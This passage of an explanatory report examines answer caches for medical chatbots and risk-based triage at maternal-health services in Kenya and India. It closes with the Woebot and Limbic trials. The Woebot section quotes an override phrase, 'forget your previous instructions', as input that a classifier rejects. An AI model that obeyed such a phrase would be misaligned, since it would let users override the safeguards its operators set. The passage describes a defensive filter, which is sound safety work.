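| HotpotQA, changed sources | 62% | 35% | 0.5% | 0% |
| mtRAG, exact repeats | 29% | 26% | 12% | 10% |
| mtRAG, rephrased | 30% | 26% | 12% | 7% |
| mtRAG, changed sources | 56.5% | 51.5% | 2% | 1.5% |

GroundedCache achieved its low error rates mostly by reusing very few stored answers. On HotpotQA, it was only about 4% faster than a system with no stored answers. On mtRAG, most of the answers it reused in these tests were wrong. The error columns also leave out mistakes in newly written answers, so a system that never reused an answer would score zero too.

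Shah attributes the low reuse on HotpotQA to an overly sensitive version check and expects a small fix to restore it. The timings make this doubtful, because removing that check did not make the system faster. Removing the support check did, but it also raised the share of wrong reused answers from 0% to 12.5% on HotpotQA and from 6.3% to 18.2% on mtRAG. Removing either the version check or the overlap check changed that share very little.

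A hospital should still keep all of the checks, because the support score counts only words of three or more characters and so ignores numbers such as "38" and "6". If a hospital shortened its fasting time from 6 hours to 4, the old answer's support score would stay the same, and only the other checks could detect the change.

Shah also tested questions that look alike but need different documents, which are the closest match to the fever pair. On HotpotQA, the unguarded cache reused answers for 62% of these questions, with no recorded errors. An answer to a different question should rarely be right, so the scoring probably missed the errors.

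### SafeCache compares the conditions

SafeCache comes closer to the difference between the two boys. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Query Similarity*, use similarity only to find a candidate answer. Software then lists the conditions on which that answer depends and the facts in the new message. For each condition *i*, it finds the most similar fact and records the similarity as *m*ᵢ, from 0 to 1. With *M* conditions, the mismatch is

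D = (1/M) × Σ(1 − mᵢ).

Suppose both parents add that the fever started today and that the boy is drinking and alert. The similarity scores here are invented, but 0.67 is plausible for the ages, since "8 years old" and "8 weeks old" share two of their three words.

| Condition of the stored answer | Closest fact in the new message | Similarity | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 38.5 | Temperature of 38.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
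| Started today | Started today | 1.00 | 0 |
| Drinking and alert | Drinking and alert | 1.00 | 0 |
| 8 years old | 8 weeks old | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The mismatch is therefore D = (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.33)/4 ≈ 0.08, which is very low. Suppose the parent of another 8-year-old writes "playing and had some juice" instead of "drinking and alert". If that line gets a match score of 0.40 and the others match perfectly, D = 0.60/4 = 0.15. The answer is right for this child, yet the child gets a worse score than the baby. The age difference also has less effect on the average as the list of conditions grows. With ten conditions, the baby's mismatch would fall to 0.03.

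SafeCache therefore checks separately for contradictions, so the average can't outweigh them. If it detects that 8 weeks contradicts 8 years, it won't send the stored answer directly. The version that Pan and colleagues tested has rules for details such as permissions, dates and booking status, but none specifically for age. A medical service would have to add one, or the baby's parent might get the answer meant for the 8-year-old.

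SafeCache also estimates how reliable the matching is, then takes one of three actions. It reuses the stored answer if the similarity is high, the risk and uncertainty are low, and nothing contradicts the answer. In less certain cases, it gives a second model both questions and the stored answer, and reuses the answer only if that model outputs "VALID". In all other cases, a model writes a new answer.

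The check for contradictions raises many false alarms, so the second model can still approve a flagged answer if the questions are similar enough. In the tests, the check flagged 9,729 cases, and the stored answer was fine in 3,169 of them. For example, one question may be about an 8-year-old and the other about a 9-year-old, but the fever advice is the same.

A missing age is harder for SafeCache to handle. If the parent doesn't give the child's age, nothing contradicts "8 years old", and the mismatch rises only to 0.25 even if the age condition has no match. The safest response is to ask how old the child is, but SafeCache has no separate action for that. The model might ask when it writes a new reply, but only if the case reaches that step.

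The test set had 3,225 pairs of stored and new requests, mainly from service bookings, customer-service tasks and questions whose answers change over time. The stored answer was still valid in about 52% of the pairs.

| Method | Requests that got a valid stored answer | Unsafe share of reused answers |
|---|---|---|
| SafeCache, strictest setting | 36.4% | 0.18% |
| SafeCache, loosest setting | 40.9% | 0.42% |
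| Similarity of at least 0.70 | 43.4% | 21.2% |
| Similarity of at least 0.90 | 39.7% | 10.4% |
| Similarity of at least 0.99 | 38.5% | 0.82% |

These rates are far better than those of Shah's GroundedCache, but the tests differ too much for a fair comparison. Pan and colleagues tested only whether valid answers had stayed valid, whereas GroundedCache could also store answers that were wrong from the start.

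The last row suggests that this test was easier than matching patients' questions. A threshold of 0.99 accepts only nearly identical wording, yet it still found about three-quarters of the reusable answers. Patients asking about washing their hair may write "shampoo", "shower" or "get my head wet", and a threshold that strict would miss most of these variations.

At the strictest setting, 9 of 4,968 reused answers were unsafe, or one in 552. If each unsafe answer caused $500 of harm, reuse would cost less than the live checks at Sankara only if fewer than about one in 650 answers were unsafe, so this rate is slightly too high. The second model's output matched the correct label in 97% of the cases it checked, but nearly all of those were suitable for reuse. Of the 50 that were not, it approved nine, or 18%, and these were the nine unsafe answers. A medical service may prefer to send such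 cases to a nurse.

### Stored answers that were wrong from the start

Checking that a stored answer fits a new question doesn't correct errors in the answer. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, tested a cache that stored a model's answers without verifying them. The questions took several steps through a database to answer. Without the cache, the five small models in the test answered only 8% to 38% of the questions correctly. With it, overall accuracy stayed almost the same, and 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong.

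The cache's error limit applied to how often a stored answer differed from what the model would say now, so a mistake the model made twice counted as agreement. Shah's exact repeats on HotpotQA point to the same problem. More than a third of the unguarded cache's reused answers were wrong, and a poor match can't explain this because the questions hadn't changed.

Current models make far fewer mistakes on patients' questions, so these percentages don't apply to hospitals. But asking the model again is still a poor way to approve an answer for storage. Zhou and colleagues did not test a cache that stores verified answers and matches them by meaning, which is the setup closest to a clinician-approved library.

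A correct entry can also give a wrong answer when the new question uses different units. In *CacheSpec* (2026), a system that reuses small programs for calculations, 135 of 175 wrong outputs came from reused entries. A common cause was that one question expected a decimal such as 0.05 and another a percentage. A library of answers about fever has to interpret a parent's "101" as Fahrenheit, or about 38.3°C.

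### When an answer expires

An answer that was right when approved can be wrong a year later. Feedback reveals this slowly, especially if the change affects only some patients. Some AI systems score each stored item by adding a point for every success and subtracting one for every failure. Zhou and colleagues show why this fails, using an item whose reliability drops from 95% to 75%. A hospital's fasting advice might similarly become less reliable as more patients start taking drugs such as Ozempic.

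A stored answer might gain one point for each success and lose one for each failure. If a change lowers its success rate from 95% to 75%, its score rises by an average of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 per use before the change and still rises by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 afterwards, even though the answer is now wrong for a quarter of patients. If each failure subtracts seven points instead, the average change is 0.95 − 0.35 = +0.60 before and 0.75 − 1.75 = −1.00 after, so the score soon falls. In one comparison, systems that weighted successes and failures equally still had about half of 156 outdated items in use at the end. A rule that set the weights separately for each item left 2% in use.

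This works only if someone knows which answers failed. Patients' feedback is no reliable guide to that, so a clinician has to check a sample. The number of checks needed to establish that an answer has reliability *r*₁ and not the lower *r*₀, with a risk δ of wrongly trusting it, is roughly

n = ln(1/δ) / [r₁ ln(r₁/r₀) + (1 − r₁) ln((1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀))].

Distinguishing a 95% success rate from a 75% one, with a 5% risk of error, takes about 21 checks (3.00/0.144). If a clinician checks every use, that takes three weeks for a question patients ask daily and 21 months for one they ask monthly, by which time the advice may have changed again. A clinician who compares the text with its source learns much more than a record of successes and failures would show, so testing of a vetted answer can start with some evidence already in its favor.

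It is faster to withdraw an answer as soon as its source changes. Zhou and colleagues' system gave no outdated answers when it was notified of every change and dropped the affected items. A hospital can do this only if it knows which answers depend on which source. It also needs to treat expiry separately from matching. FreshCache, a method mentioned in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), does this and limits the risk that a reused answer is out of date.

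### What a medical library has to record

Each stored answer therefore needs at least four pieces of information beside its text: the population it covers, the exclusions, the version of the source and the date of the next review. For the fever answers, the entries could look like this:

| | Older child | Young baby |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Care at home, with warning signs | Call 111 now |
| Population | 6 months or older, 38°C or higher | Under 3 months, 38°C or higher |
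| Exclusions | Rash, dehydration, fever for 5 days or more, other NHS warning signs | Signs that need a 999 call; possibly recent vaccination |
| Source version | NHS page reviewed 3 January 2024 | NHS page reviewed 3 January 2024 |
| Next review | 3 January 2027 | 3 January 2027 |

Babies from three to six months need a third entry, because the NHS sets their threshold for calling 111 at 39°C.

**Population.** If a stored answer gives the age it applies to as a range, software can compare numbers instead of phrases. A 9-year-old fits "6 months or older" and an 8-week-old doesn't, so neither case needs a similarity score or a second model. If the new question doesn't include the patient's age, the service can ask for it or look it up. The population may also have to include the patient's surgeon when doctors disagree, as CataractBot's doctors did about hair washing.

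**Exclusions.** Someone has to choose between sources for the baby's answer, because they disagree about recent vaccination. NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde makes an exception for babies vaccinated in the last 48 hours and tells their parents to follow the advice from the vaccination appointment. The national NHS page has no such exception, and NICE notes that some vaccines cause fever but keeps these babies in the high-risk group. Babies in Glasgow get their vaccines from eight weeks, so the boy in the example might have had his that morning.

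A stored answer needs separate entries for its **source version** and **review date** because either can change alone. NICE's *April 2025 exceptional surveillance of fever in under 5s* (2025) reviewed the guideline's section on the risk of serious illness and left it unchanged. In November 2025, NICE updated some of the guideline's links without changing the advice, according to its *Update information*. A library that tracked only the date of the whole document would have withdrawn its fever answers because a few links had changed. GroundedCache's approach is better here because it stores a fingerprint of each passage, so a clinician would need to recheck an answer only when the relevant passage changed.

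A service also has to decide what to do with an answer that nobody reviews in time. It can withdraw the answer and send every question it covered to a clinician, or keep using text whose approval has lapsed. The choice should depend on the harm an outdated answer could do. "Call 111 now" can stay in use for a few days past its date, because the parent will reach someone who can assess the baby. Advice to stay at home should go back to a clinician on the day it expires.

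## Three maternal health services that sort questions by risk

Three services for pregnant women and new mothers, one in Kenya and two in India, sort questions by risk, because a nurse's review may save a life when an eight-week-old has a fever but usually adds little when a woman asks whether she can eat avocados during pregnancy. The services bring dangerous questions to a nurse first, or answer them with wording that experts have approved, and take fewer precautions with the rest. If the software mistakes an emergency for a routine question, the mother loses the protection that clinicians set up for her.

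### PROMPTS: nurses for the urgent questions

PROMPTS is a free text-message service for mothers in Kenya that works on the most basic phones, in English and Swahili. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, meant it only to send messages. According to Alramamneh's *Technology in support of maternity*, the team accidentally set it up to accept replies and found out when mothers began texting back. At first a single agent answered up to 100 questions a day, according to AWS (2025).

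By 2025 the service was receiving 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day. AI answered about 70% of them, and about a dozen nurses handled the urgent or complicated ones, according to Hamilton's *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*. MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*, a more recent page, gives a figure of more than 15,000 questions a day.

A dozen nurses who each work five eight-hour days a week provide about 69 hours of work per day. That is 25 seconds for each of 10,000 questions, about as long as the surgeons at Sankara took to approve a draft they didn't change. The nurses would have no time left to phone anyone, which is probably the most valuable thing they do. When a message contains a danger sign such as bleeding or reduced movement of the baby, a member of staff calls the mother and refers her to a hospital if necessary.

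Jacaranda's co-director says in Fast Forward's *Sathy Rajasekharan is Transforming Maternal Healthcare With AI* (2025) that about 5% of questions are urgent. Alramamneh puts the share at 7%. If a call takes five minutes, 500 calls a day fill 42 of the 69 hours. That leaves 27 hours, or a little under 40 seconds for each of the other 2,500 questions that the software passes on.

### From stored replies to a second model's score

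Jacaranda added the first AI in 2019 to sort messages by urgency and send pre-written replies. The news site Context reported that PROMPTS still worked this way while Jacaranda was preparing its own language model, UlizaLlama, for the service. Since 2024 a model has written the replies, taking into account the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age.

Jacaranda's staff first verified the AI's guidance, and the team automated more of the replies once it was confident that the model did at least as well as a human. In late 2024, Citizen Digital's *PROMPTS* described the resulting system. For routine questions, one model writes a tailored reply and a second model audits it. If the reply passes a score of 90%, PROMPTS sends it without a clinician reading it. For urgent questions, the model's draft goes to the help desk, where staff review it and decide whether to answer by text or phone the mother.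 *Demo*, a later paper on the model behind PROMPTS, also mentions an automated auditor that checks replies in live use.

Jacaranda has not published the comparison that gave it this confidence, and it is unclear what the 90% measures or how often the auditor passes a bad reply. Rajasekharan gives the example of a Kenyan mother who writes "my baby is not playing", meaning that she can't feel the baby move in the womb. A model without local training takes this as a remark about a newborn's development. An auditing model with the same gap could give a high score to a reply about toys. Jacaranda knows about this phrase and has trained its model on local messages. The remaining danger is phrases that nobody has noticed yet, and Rajasekharan says the team watches for such rare errors through audits and periodic reviews.

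Hamilton quotes Jacaranda's technology director, Jay Patel, as saying that the model classifies the type and urgency of a question with 90–93% accuracy. Like MomConnect's 85%, this figure doesn't measure how many emergencies the software misses. Alramamneh reports an estimate that the program makes errors in 30% of cases, which, taken literally, would mean about 2,100 faulty automatic replies a day. But 30% is also the share of questions that go to nurses, so Alramamneh may have counted those as errors.

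Evidence from a randomised trial supports the service as a whole. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 6,139 women from 40 health facilities, about half of whom attended facilities that offered PROMPTS. Women at those facilities knew more danger signs in pregnancy and were more likely to have the recommended check-ups. The trial found no significant effect on its overall measure of whether women sought care for danger signs, although care-seeking for mothers' own danger signs after birth rose by about two percentage points.

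The trial ran in 2021 and 2022, before PROMPTS moved to replies generated by a language model, so it provides no evidence about the safety of those replies. The software answered roughly 86% of messages automatically during the trial, compared with 70% later, which suggests that the move did not increase the share of questions PROMPTS handles without staff.

### What 74 cents pays for

Hamilton gives the cost of PROMPTS as 74 cents per mother. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care* shows that this is the cost per woman enrolled, not per answer. Each woman gets 10 to 40 messages a month during pregnancy and about 10 a month in the year after birth, as well as appointment reminders and surveys about her care. A woman who joins four months before the birth would receive about 160 to 280 messages, so the 74 cents would come to a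 quarter to half a cent per message, even if she never asked a question.

The figure does set a rough upper limit on the average cost of an answer. Alramamneh reports that 650,000 mothers were on the platform in 2024. If about that many join each year, 10,000 questions a day is 5.6 per mother. If all 74 cents went on answering questions, each answer would cost 13 cents on average. If the automatic answers cost nothing, each of the nurses' answers would cost up to 44 cents. Both true costs must be lower, because the 74 cents also covers messages and enrolment.

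Other sources give higher totals, which raise these limits. Patel told Citizen Digital that the service costs about a dollar per user until a year after birth. Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health*, a funder's page from September 2025, gives a figure of about $2.50 per mother. At that total, a nurse's answer could cost up to $1.50. The sources don't explain the differences, but they may count different expenses. Jacaranda aims to reach $1.50 per mother in 2026 by spending less on computing, messaging and enrolment, and doesn't list nurses' time among the savings.

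### Noora Health: a model finds the symptoms and rules decide

Noora Health, a non-profit that trains families in Indian hospitals to care for mothers and newborns, also answers their questions on WhatsApp after they go home. Its nurses handle more than 50,000 medical queries a month. They answer the routine ones and refer emergencies to in-person care. AI helps them find the emergencies in the queue but never writes to a patient.

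*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Noora Health replaced its original system, which gave a model the patient's message and a list of danger signs and asked whether the message described an emergency. When the model was wrong, staff had to read its reasoning one message at a time to find out why. Any change to the instructions could also make previously correct decisions wrong, so the team had to repeat a full evaluation after each one.

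The new system, TRACE, splits the work between a model and a set of rules. A mother might write "bachcha move nahi kar raha", Hindi in Roman letters for "the baby isn't moving". TRACE handles this in three steps:

1. A model translates the message into English.
2. A model picks out the symptoms from a vocabulary that clinicians wrote, which links 745 everyday phrases to 184 symptoms. Here it finds "reduced fetal movement". It also notes details such as the stage of pregnancy, if the message gives them.
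3. Ordinary software applies the clinicians' rules to the symptoms and the patient's stored profile. In the first three months, when a woman can't yet feel the baby move, this is not an emergency. Later in pregnancy it is.

Clinicians initially wrote 231 rules. Of these, 141 need only one symptom, such as a seizure. The other 90 also depend on a second symptom or on the patient's circumstances. Burning urination in pregnancy, for example, becomes an emergency only if the woman also has a fever. Clinicians at Noora Health therefore vet the decision about urgency, not the answer. Adding a phrase such as "my baby is not playing" would need only one new line in the vocabulary.

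It makes sense not to leave the final decision to the model. *Script Gap* (2025), which used real messages to an Indian maternal health organisation, found that models sorted messages in Roman script less reliably, even when their explanations interpreted the message correctly. Most of Noora Health's messages are in Roman script.

### How TRACE performed

Jagga and colleagues tested TRACE on 427 real queries, 147 of which clinicians had labelled as emergencies. They also tested a version that gave the new rules to a model and let it decide. The counts below follow from their published rates.

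| System | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of danger signs (old system) | 83 | 64 | 44 | 0.565 |
| Model with the clinicians' rules | 123 | 24 | 87 | 0.837 |
| TRACE | 119 | 28 | 73 | 0.810 |

Almost all of the improvement came from writing down the rules. A model that read them caught about as many emergencies as TRACE, and the small differences between the two could be due to chance. TRACE's advantage is that staff can see which step failed. Not counting translation, it costs 0.093 cents per query, compared with 0.060 cents for the model with rules. At 50,000 queries a month, the difference is less than $17, though Jagga and colleagues call it an obstacle to growth.

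Two errors show how this visibility helps with corrections. TRACE missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the rule applied only to women whom Noora Health had enrolled as high-risk, and she was in a general programme. The clinicians could fix that by widening the rule. Another woman asked what to do about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs, and the model recorded that she had trouble breathing. Changing a rule wouldn't fix that error, so it went to the engineers.

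Clinicians have added 48 rules since TRACE went live in June 2026, without needing to repeat the full evaluation. A new rule can't change how the model extracts symptoms from messages, but it can still cause errors. One existing rule treated any prolonged bleeding after birth as an emergency and raised a false alarm about a woman a month after her caesarean. Noora Health could test each new rule with little effort by applying it to symptoms the model has already extracted from old messages.

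The two clinicians who labelled the test queries agreed on 83% of them, and the senior one decided the rest. Some of the 28 missed emergencies may therefore be queries that another clinician would also have considered routine.

In live use, TRACE has sorted 152,421 queries and flagged 28,535 (18.7%) as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of those flags as false alarms, compared with 38% in the test. Part of the reason must be that everyday messages are easier to sort. TRACE flagged 26% of non-emergency queries in the test, and at that rate it would have flagged at least 26% of live queries, not 18.7%, even if none had been urgent. Nurses under time pressure may also leave some false alarms uncorrected.

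Jagga and colleagues say that nurses have not reported more missed emergencies than before. This is weak evidence, because nurses notice a false alarm at once but may not recognise or report a missed emergency. Jagga and colleagues also say the old system's main problem was false alarms, but in the test that system raised the fewest false alarms and missed 44% of the emergencies.

Nurses let about 23,500 flags stand. If those were 81% of all emergencies, which was TRACE's recall in the test, TRACE missed roughly 5,500 more, or about one in every 23 messages it didn't flag. The true number could be much lower if live messages are easier than the test messages, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

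### Less than a minute per message

A nurse at Noora Health still has to answer the messages that TRACE doesn't flag. An earlier figure gives an idea of how quickly. Stanford Impact Labs' *Strengthening Maternal and Infant Care through GenAI Mobile Messaging* reports that 20 staff processed around 10,000 messages a day from India, Bangladesh and Indonesia. That is 500 messages each, so in an eight-hour day

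28,800 seconds / 500 = 57.6 seconds per message.

In that time staff had to classify the message, search a bank of stored knowledge, assess the risk and decide what to do.

This is an average over all messages, some of which probably needed little or no reply. The current 50,000 medical queries a month come to just under 2,000 a day in a six-day working week. If the same 20 people handled only those, they could spend five minutes on each. The time for a medical question probably lies between the two estimates, and a nurse who spends 20 seconds on a simple one has more time for a complicated one.

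Sorting questions by risk doesn't get urgent ones answered sooner when no staff are working. Noora Health's undated documentation lists live support hours as 7 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. If those hours still apply and also cover emergencies, a message sent just after closing time before the day off would wait 34 hours for a reply, even if it was flagged.

### The Nivi chatbot: fixed replies to danger signs

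The other Indian service has no nurse in the conversation. Nivi, a health technology company, sends women weekly WhatsApp messages about pregnancy in English, Hindi and Assamese. The service used to invite questions but could answer only from a script. Jha, Jain and colleagues built a new version with an Indian hospital, a public health organisation and Nivi, and describe it in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (2026).

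Their software first looks for signs that the woman is pregnant, has recently given birth or is asking about a newborn. It then searches for phrases that signal danger, such as "heavy bleeding" or "can't breathe". If it finds none, it compares the message with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms, using the same kind of similarity score as LENOHA. If the match is close, it sends an emergency reply. If the match is looser, it advises the woman to seek care the same day. Experts wrote the templates for both replies in advance. Separate templates for suicidal thoughts and domestic violence include helpline numbers.

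The urgency of a symptom depends on whether it occurs during pregnancy, after birth or in a newborn. A fever of 102°F (38.9°C) calls for same-day care in a pregnant woman but is an emergency in a newborn. A severe headache with changes in vision is an emergency in pregnancy because it can signal pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The experts rated the same symptoms after birth as needing same-day care. Pre-eclampsia can also begin after birth, so other clinicians might have chosen a different rating, but they can see this one in the table and challenge it.

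If nothing suggests danger, the software fetches seven passages from guidelines that the partners selected, and GPT-4 Turbo writes an answer from them. The model must begin its output with an urgency label, and if it labels the question an emergency, the woman still gets the template instead of the model's answer. Experts have vetted the exact wording of answers to questions that suggest danger, but only the sources for the other answers.

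The software ignores a danger phrase if a word such as "no" or "not" appears in the 50 characters before it, so that it doesn't react to "no heavy bleeding". As described, this simple rule would also make it ignore the bleeding in "I am not feeling well, heavy bleeding since morning", though the comparison with the 22 descriptions or the model might still catch it.

### 150 written cases and 781 real questions

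Jha and colleagues tested the sorting on 150 expert-designed cases, 90 of which needed urgent care. The chatbot recognised 78 of the 90, a recall of 86.7%, and raised 9 false alarms among the other 60. It caught 43 of the 45 cases that needed help immediately (95.6%) and 35 of the 45 that needed it the same day (77.8%). With only 45 immediate cases, the true share of such emergencies it misses could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 15%.

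Jha and colleagues counted a case as caught if either the quick first filter or the model flagged it, although they present the result as the filter's performance, with the model as a further safeguard. The 12 missed cases had therefore got past both, and in live use those women would have received an ordinary generated answer.

They also ran the chatbot on 781 questions that women had sent to Nivi. It sent a template in only 17 cases, of which 4 were emergency replies and 13 were refusals of questions it classified as off-topic. Experts agreed with all four emergency replies and 11 of the refusals. One of the two wrong refusals went to a woman who had described a vague pain that could have been serious.

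The experts checked the routing only where the chatbot had sent a template, so this part of the study can't show how many of the other 764 questions were emergencies. Four is low compared with the roughly 39 there would have been if 5% of the questions had been urgent, as at PROMPTS. Women may have had little reason to report an emergency to a service that could not answer freely. If so, the new version could attract more urgent questions.

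Jha and colleagues used another model, Gemini Pro, to judge the quality of the answers. It scored all 781 replies on 14 criteria from 1 (best) to 3. The average for correctness improved from 1.57 with guideline passages alone to 1.39 when the team added the safety sorting. The templates can't explain much of this, because moving even 17 replies from the worst score to the best would change the average by only 0.04. If the version that the judge scored used templates as rarely as the final one, most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps stricter instructions to the model.

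The judge needed correction too. An early version agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time, because it marked answers down for admitting uncertainty and treated advice based on Indian guidelines as mistaken. Giving it the guideline passages improved its agreement with the experts. The judge also helped reveal that the templates existed only in English, so a woman who reported heavy bleeding in Assamese would have been told to seek help in a message she might not be able to read.

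Three medical professionals then checked a sample of 59 generated answers, some from versions with the guidelines and some from versions without. They found serious factual errors in two answers and no serious safety problems. One suggested that slow growth of the baby might be normal, without stressing that a clinician should assess it. The other reassured a woman about her stage of pregnancy although she hadn't said what it was.

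Nivi has since begun a small pilot. *Building a Maternal Health Chatbot* (Xu, Jha and Gottron) describes plans to randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare how they use it and what they report about their health behaviour.

### What happens to a mother whose emergency the software misses

The three services fail in different ways because clinicians control a different part of each.

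| Service | What clinicians vet | Who reads a routine question before the reply | If the software misses an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTS | Answers, through audits; drafts for urgent questions | Nobody, unless the software passes it on | The mother may get a generated reply within minutes |
| Noora Health | Rules for urgency | A nurse | She waits in the ordinary queue |
| Nivi chatbot | Emergency templates and source documents | Nobody | She gets a generated reply at once |

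Missing an emergency is least dangerous at Noora Health, where a nurse will eventually read the message and can recognise the emergency, so the harm comes from the delay. At the other two services, a person may never see the message. A quick, friendly reply can also be worse than none, because a woman who reads reassuring advice may stay at home when she might otherwise have gone to a clinic.

The number of missed emergencies depends on the number of questions *N*, the urgent share *u* and the recall *r*:

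N × u × (1 − r).

PROMPTS has not published its recall. With 10,000 questions a day, 5% of them urgent, it would miss 95 emergencies a day at TRACE's recall of 81%, and 22 at the 95.6% that the Nivi chatbot achieved for immediate emergencies. Some of the women whose emergencies were missed would still reach a nurse, because the software also passes on complicated questions that it doesn't classify as urgent. Others would get an automatic reply that correctly tells them to go to hospital. The rest would depend on writing again or deciding for themselves that something is wrong.

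A lower alarm threshold would catch more urgent questions, but at PROMPTS each extra false alarm could mean another phone call. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of the 9,500 questions that are not urgent, the nurses would have 475 more calls a day, almost double the current number. At five minutes each, the extra calls would take about 40 hours, which is more time than the nurses have left for all their other messages.

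### Checking answers after they go out

Included Health, a US online care company, combines sorting by risk with a review of answers that patients have already received. The company's paper *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* reports a pilot with half of its patients from June to August 2025. The company's assistant, which uses GPT-4, sorts questions into standard, high-risk and emergency tiers. It answers routine questions and directs riskier ones to staff.

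Physicians, nurses and a pharmacist read every clinical conversation, working daily for seven weeks. They judged 96% of the replies clinically accurate. The service sorted 80% of queries correctly, and 65% fewer standard-risk queries went straight to the support team than before. The company recommends continuing human review after launch, since gaps in the sorting may appear only with use.

Included Health also reports that its safeguard failed to respond in 1.7% of high-risk cases, and that the assistant still gave those patients accurate guidance and directed them to care. It is unclear from the wording whether the 1.7% is a share of high-risk cases or of all conversations. If it is a share of all conversations, and one in ten was high-risk, the safeguard missed 17% of high-risk cases. The result for these patients is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own staff.

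A full review for a few weeks can establish how often a new system goes wrong, and a service can then check a sample. How large the sample must be depends on how rare an error the service wants to rule out. If clinicians find no harmful reply among *n* random ones, the true rate could still be as high as about

3/n,

with 95% confidence. For the 59 answers from the Nivi chatbot this gives 5%, and the slightly different method that Jha and colleagues used gives 6.1%. That is one answer in 16, which would be far too many for a medical service. To show that fewer than one reply in a thousand is harmful, clinicians would have to read about 3,000 without finding any.

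A service as busy as PROMPTS could do this. If each reply took 21 seconds, as unchanged drafts did for Sankara's doctors, one nurse could read 100 automatic replies a day in 35 minutes, or 3,000 a month. Reading all 7,000 each day would take 41 hours, well over half of the nurses' working time. Checking carefully for hidden emergencies would probably take longer than 21 seconds a reply.

But a random sample finds missed emergencies slowly. If 35 of the 7,000 automatic replies went to women who needed urgent care, a sample of 100 would contain none of them on about six days out of ten. Nurses could instead sample from messages that mention a symptom. If those made up a tenth of the total and included all 35, a sample of 100 would contain about five. Nurses would still need some random messages, because a search for symptoms would miss "my baby is not playing". If they read the sample on the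 day the messages arrive, they can also phone the women whose emergencies the software missed.

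## Generated replies compared with scripted and clinician-written ones

PROMPTS and the Nivi chatbot both replaced scripted replies with generated ones, and Nivi plans to test its two versions against each other. The makers of Woebot, a US chatbot for people with low mood or anxiety, ran such a test in October 2023. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, randomly assigned 160 adults to use one of two versions of the app for two weeks. One version followed fixed rules, while the other used a language model for parts of the conversation. Neither the participants nor the study's statistician knew which version each person had.

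### Which parts of Woebot the model wrote

Both versions asked users how they felt and why, summarised the problem and asked whether the summary was right. Users in a low mood then practised challenging a negative thought, and those in a good mood wrote down three things they were grateful for. In the partly generated version, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 handled most of these steps, and a smaller model handled the gratitude journal. When a user wrote that the day had been stressful and that they were depressed, the model replied that the stress seemed to have left them feeling down and asked if that was right.

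Users never had direct access to the model. A classifier first checked messages for signs that users meant to harm themselves or others. Those messages were kept from the model, and Woebot offered a list of helplines instead. A second classifier rejected off-topic messages, including commands such as "forget your previous instructions". The model's instructions prohibited diagnoses, medical advice and offensive language. Microsoft's content filter screened messages and replies, and a final check looked for banned words and formatting errors.

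| | Scripted (79 people) | Partly generated (81 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Days of use | 9 | 10 |
| Sessions | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 342 | 267 |
| Problems understood, according to the user | 178 of 258 (69%) | 286 of 292 (98%) |
| Serious or device-related adverse events | 0 | 0 |

After the trial, the team read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules, but four were odd. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written a little Spanish, and one told a user with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

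The two versions differed most clearly in how often Woebot correctly identified the user's problem. This measure has little to do with medical correctness, since a reply that restates the user's own words will usually pass. Users of the scripted version had more sessions and exchanges, perhaps because the script has to repeat a question after getting the problem wrong. The blinding seems to have worked. In the generated group, 66% guessed their version correctly, compared with 34% in the scripted group. If people had only two options, about two-thirds of each group thought they were talking to generative AI.

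### What 81 users and two weeks can rule out

Campellone and colleagues did not design the trial to detect differences between the versions. By a rough calculation, satisfaction with the generated version could be anywhere from 2.4 points lower to 1.4 points higher. The trial was large enough to detect a gap as wide as 98% versus 69%, but not a small drop in satisfaction.

It is weaker still on safety. By the rule of three, the 3/n formula that also applies to Nivi's 59 answers, no events among 81 users leaves a true rate of up to

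3/81 ≈ 3.7%.

A service with 10,000 users could therefore seriously harm as many as 370 of them in two weeks without contradicting this result. Counting replies instead of people gives a lower limit of one in 736, but replies to the same person aren't independent, and all three Spanish replies came from one session. A trial would need about 2,300 people per version for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% harm rate from a 2% rate, and it would still miss any harm that takes longer than two weeks to appear.

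The trial also excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a plan or intent to do so. The classifier flagged worrying language from 17 users of the generated version and 13 of the scripted one, and the model never saw those messages. The clean record therefore supports the combination of filters, scripts and model, but it can't show how the model would answer someone in crisis.

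Woebot Health paid for the trial and employed all of its authors. The company announced in April 2025 that it would retire its app on June 30, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), so a larger trial of this product is unlikely.

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial of another product, Limbic Care, an app that adapts therapy exercises to the user's problems in conversation. For six weeks, 540 US adults with anxiety or depression received the same therapy course, either through the app or as a static digital workbook. App users opened their material 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but symptoms changed by similar amounts in both groups, and adverse events did not differ. Participants knew which version they had, and Limbic's own researchers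 ran the trial. Generated text did not clearly increase use in the Woebot trial, where both versions talked to the user, so much of Limbic's gain in use may come from the conversational format rather than from generated text.

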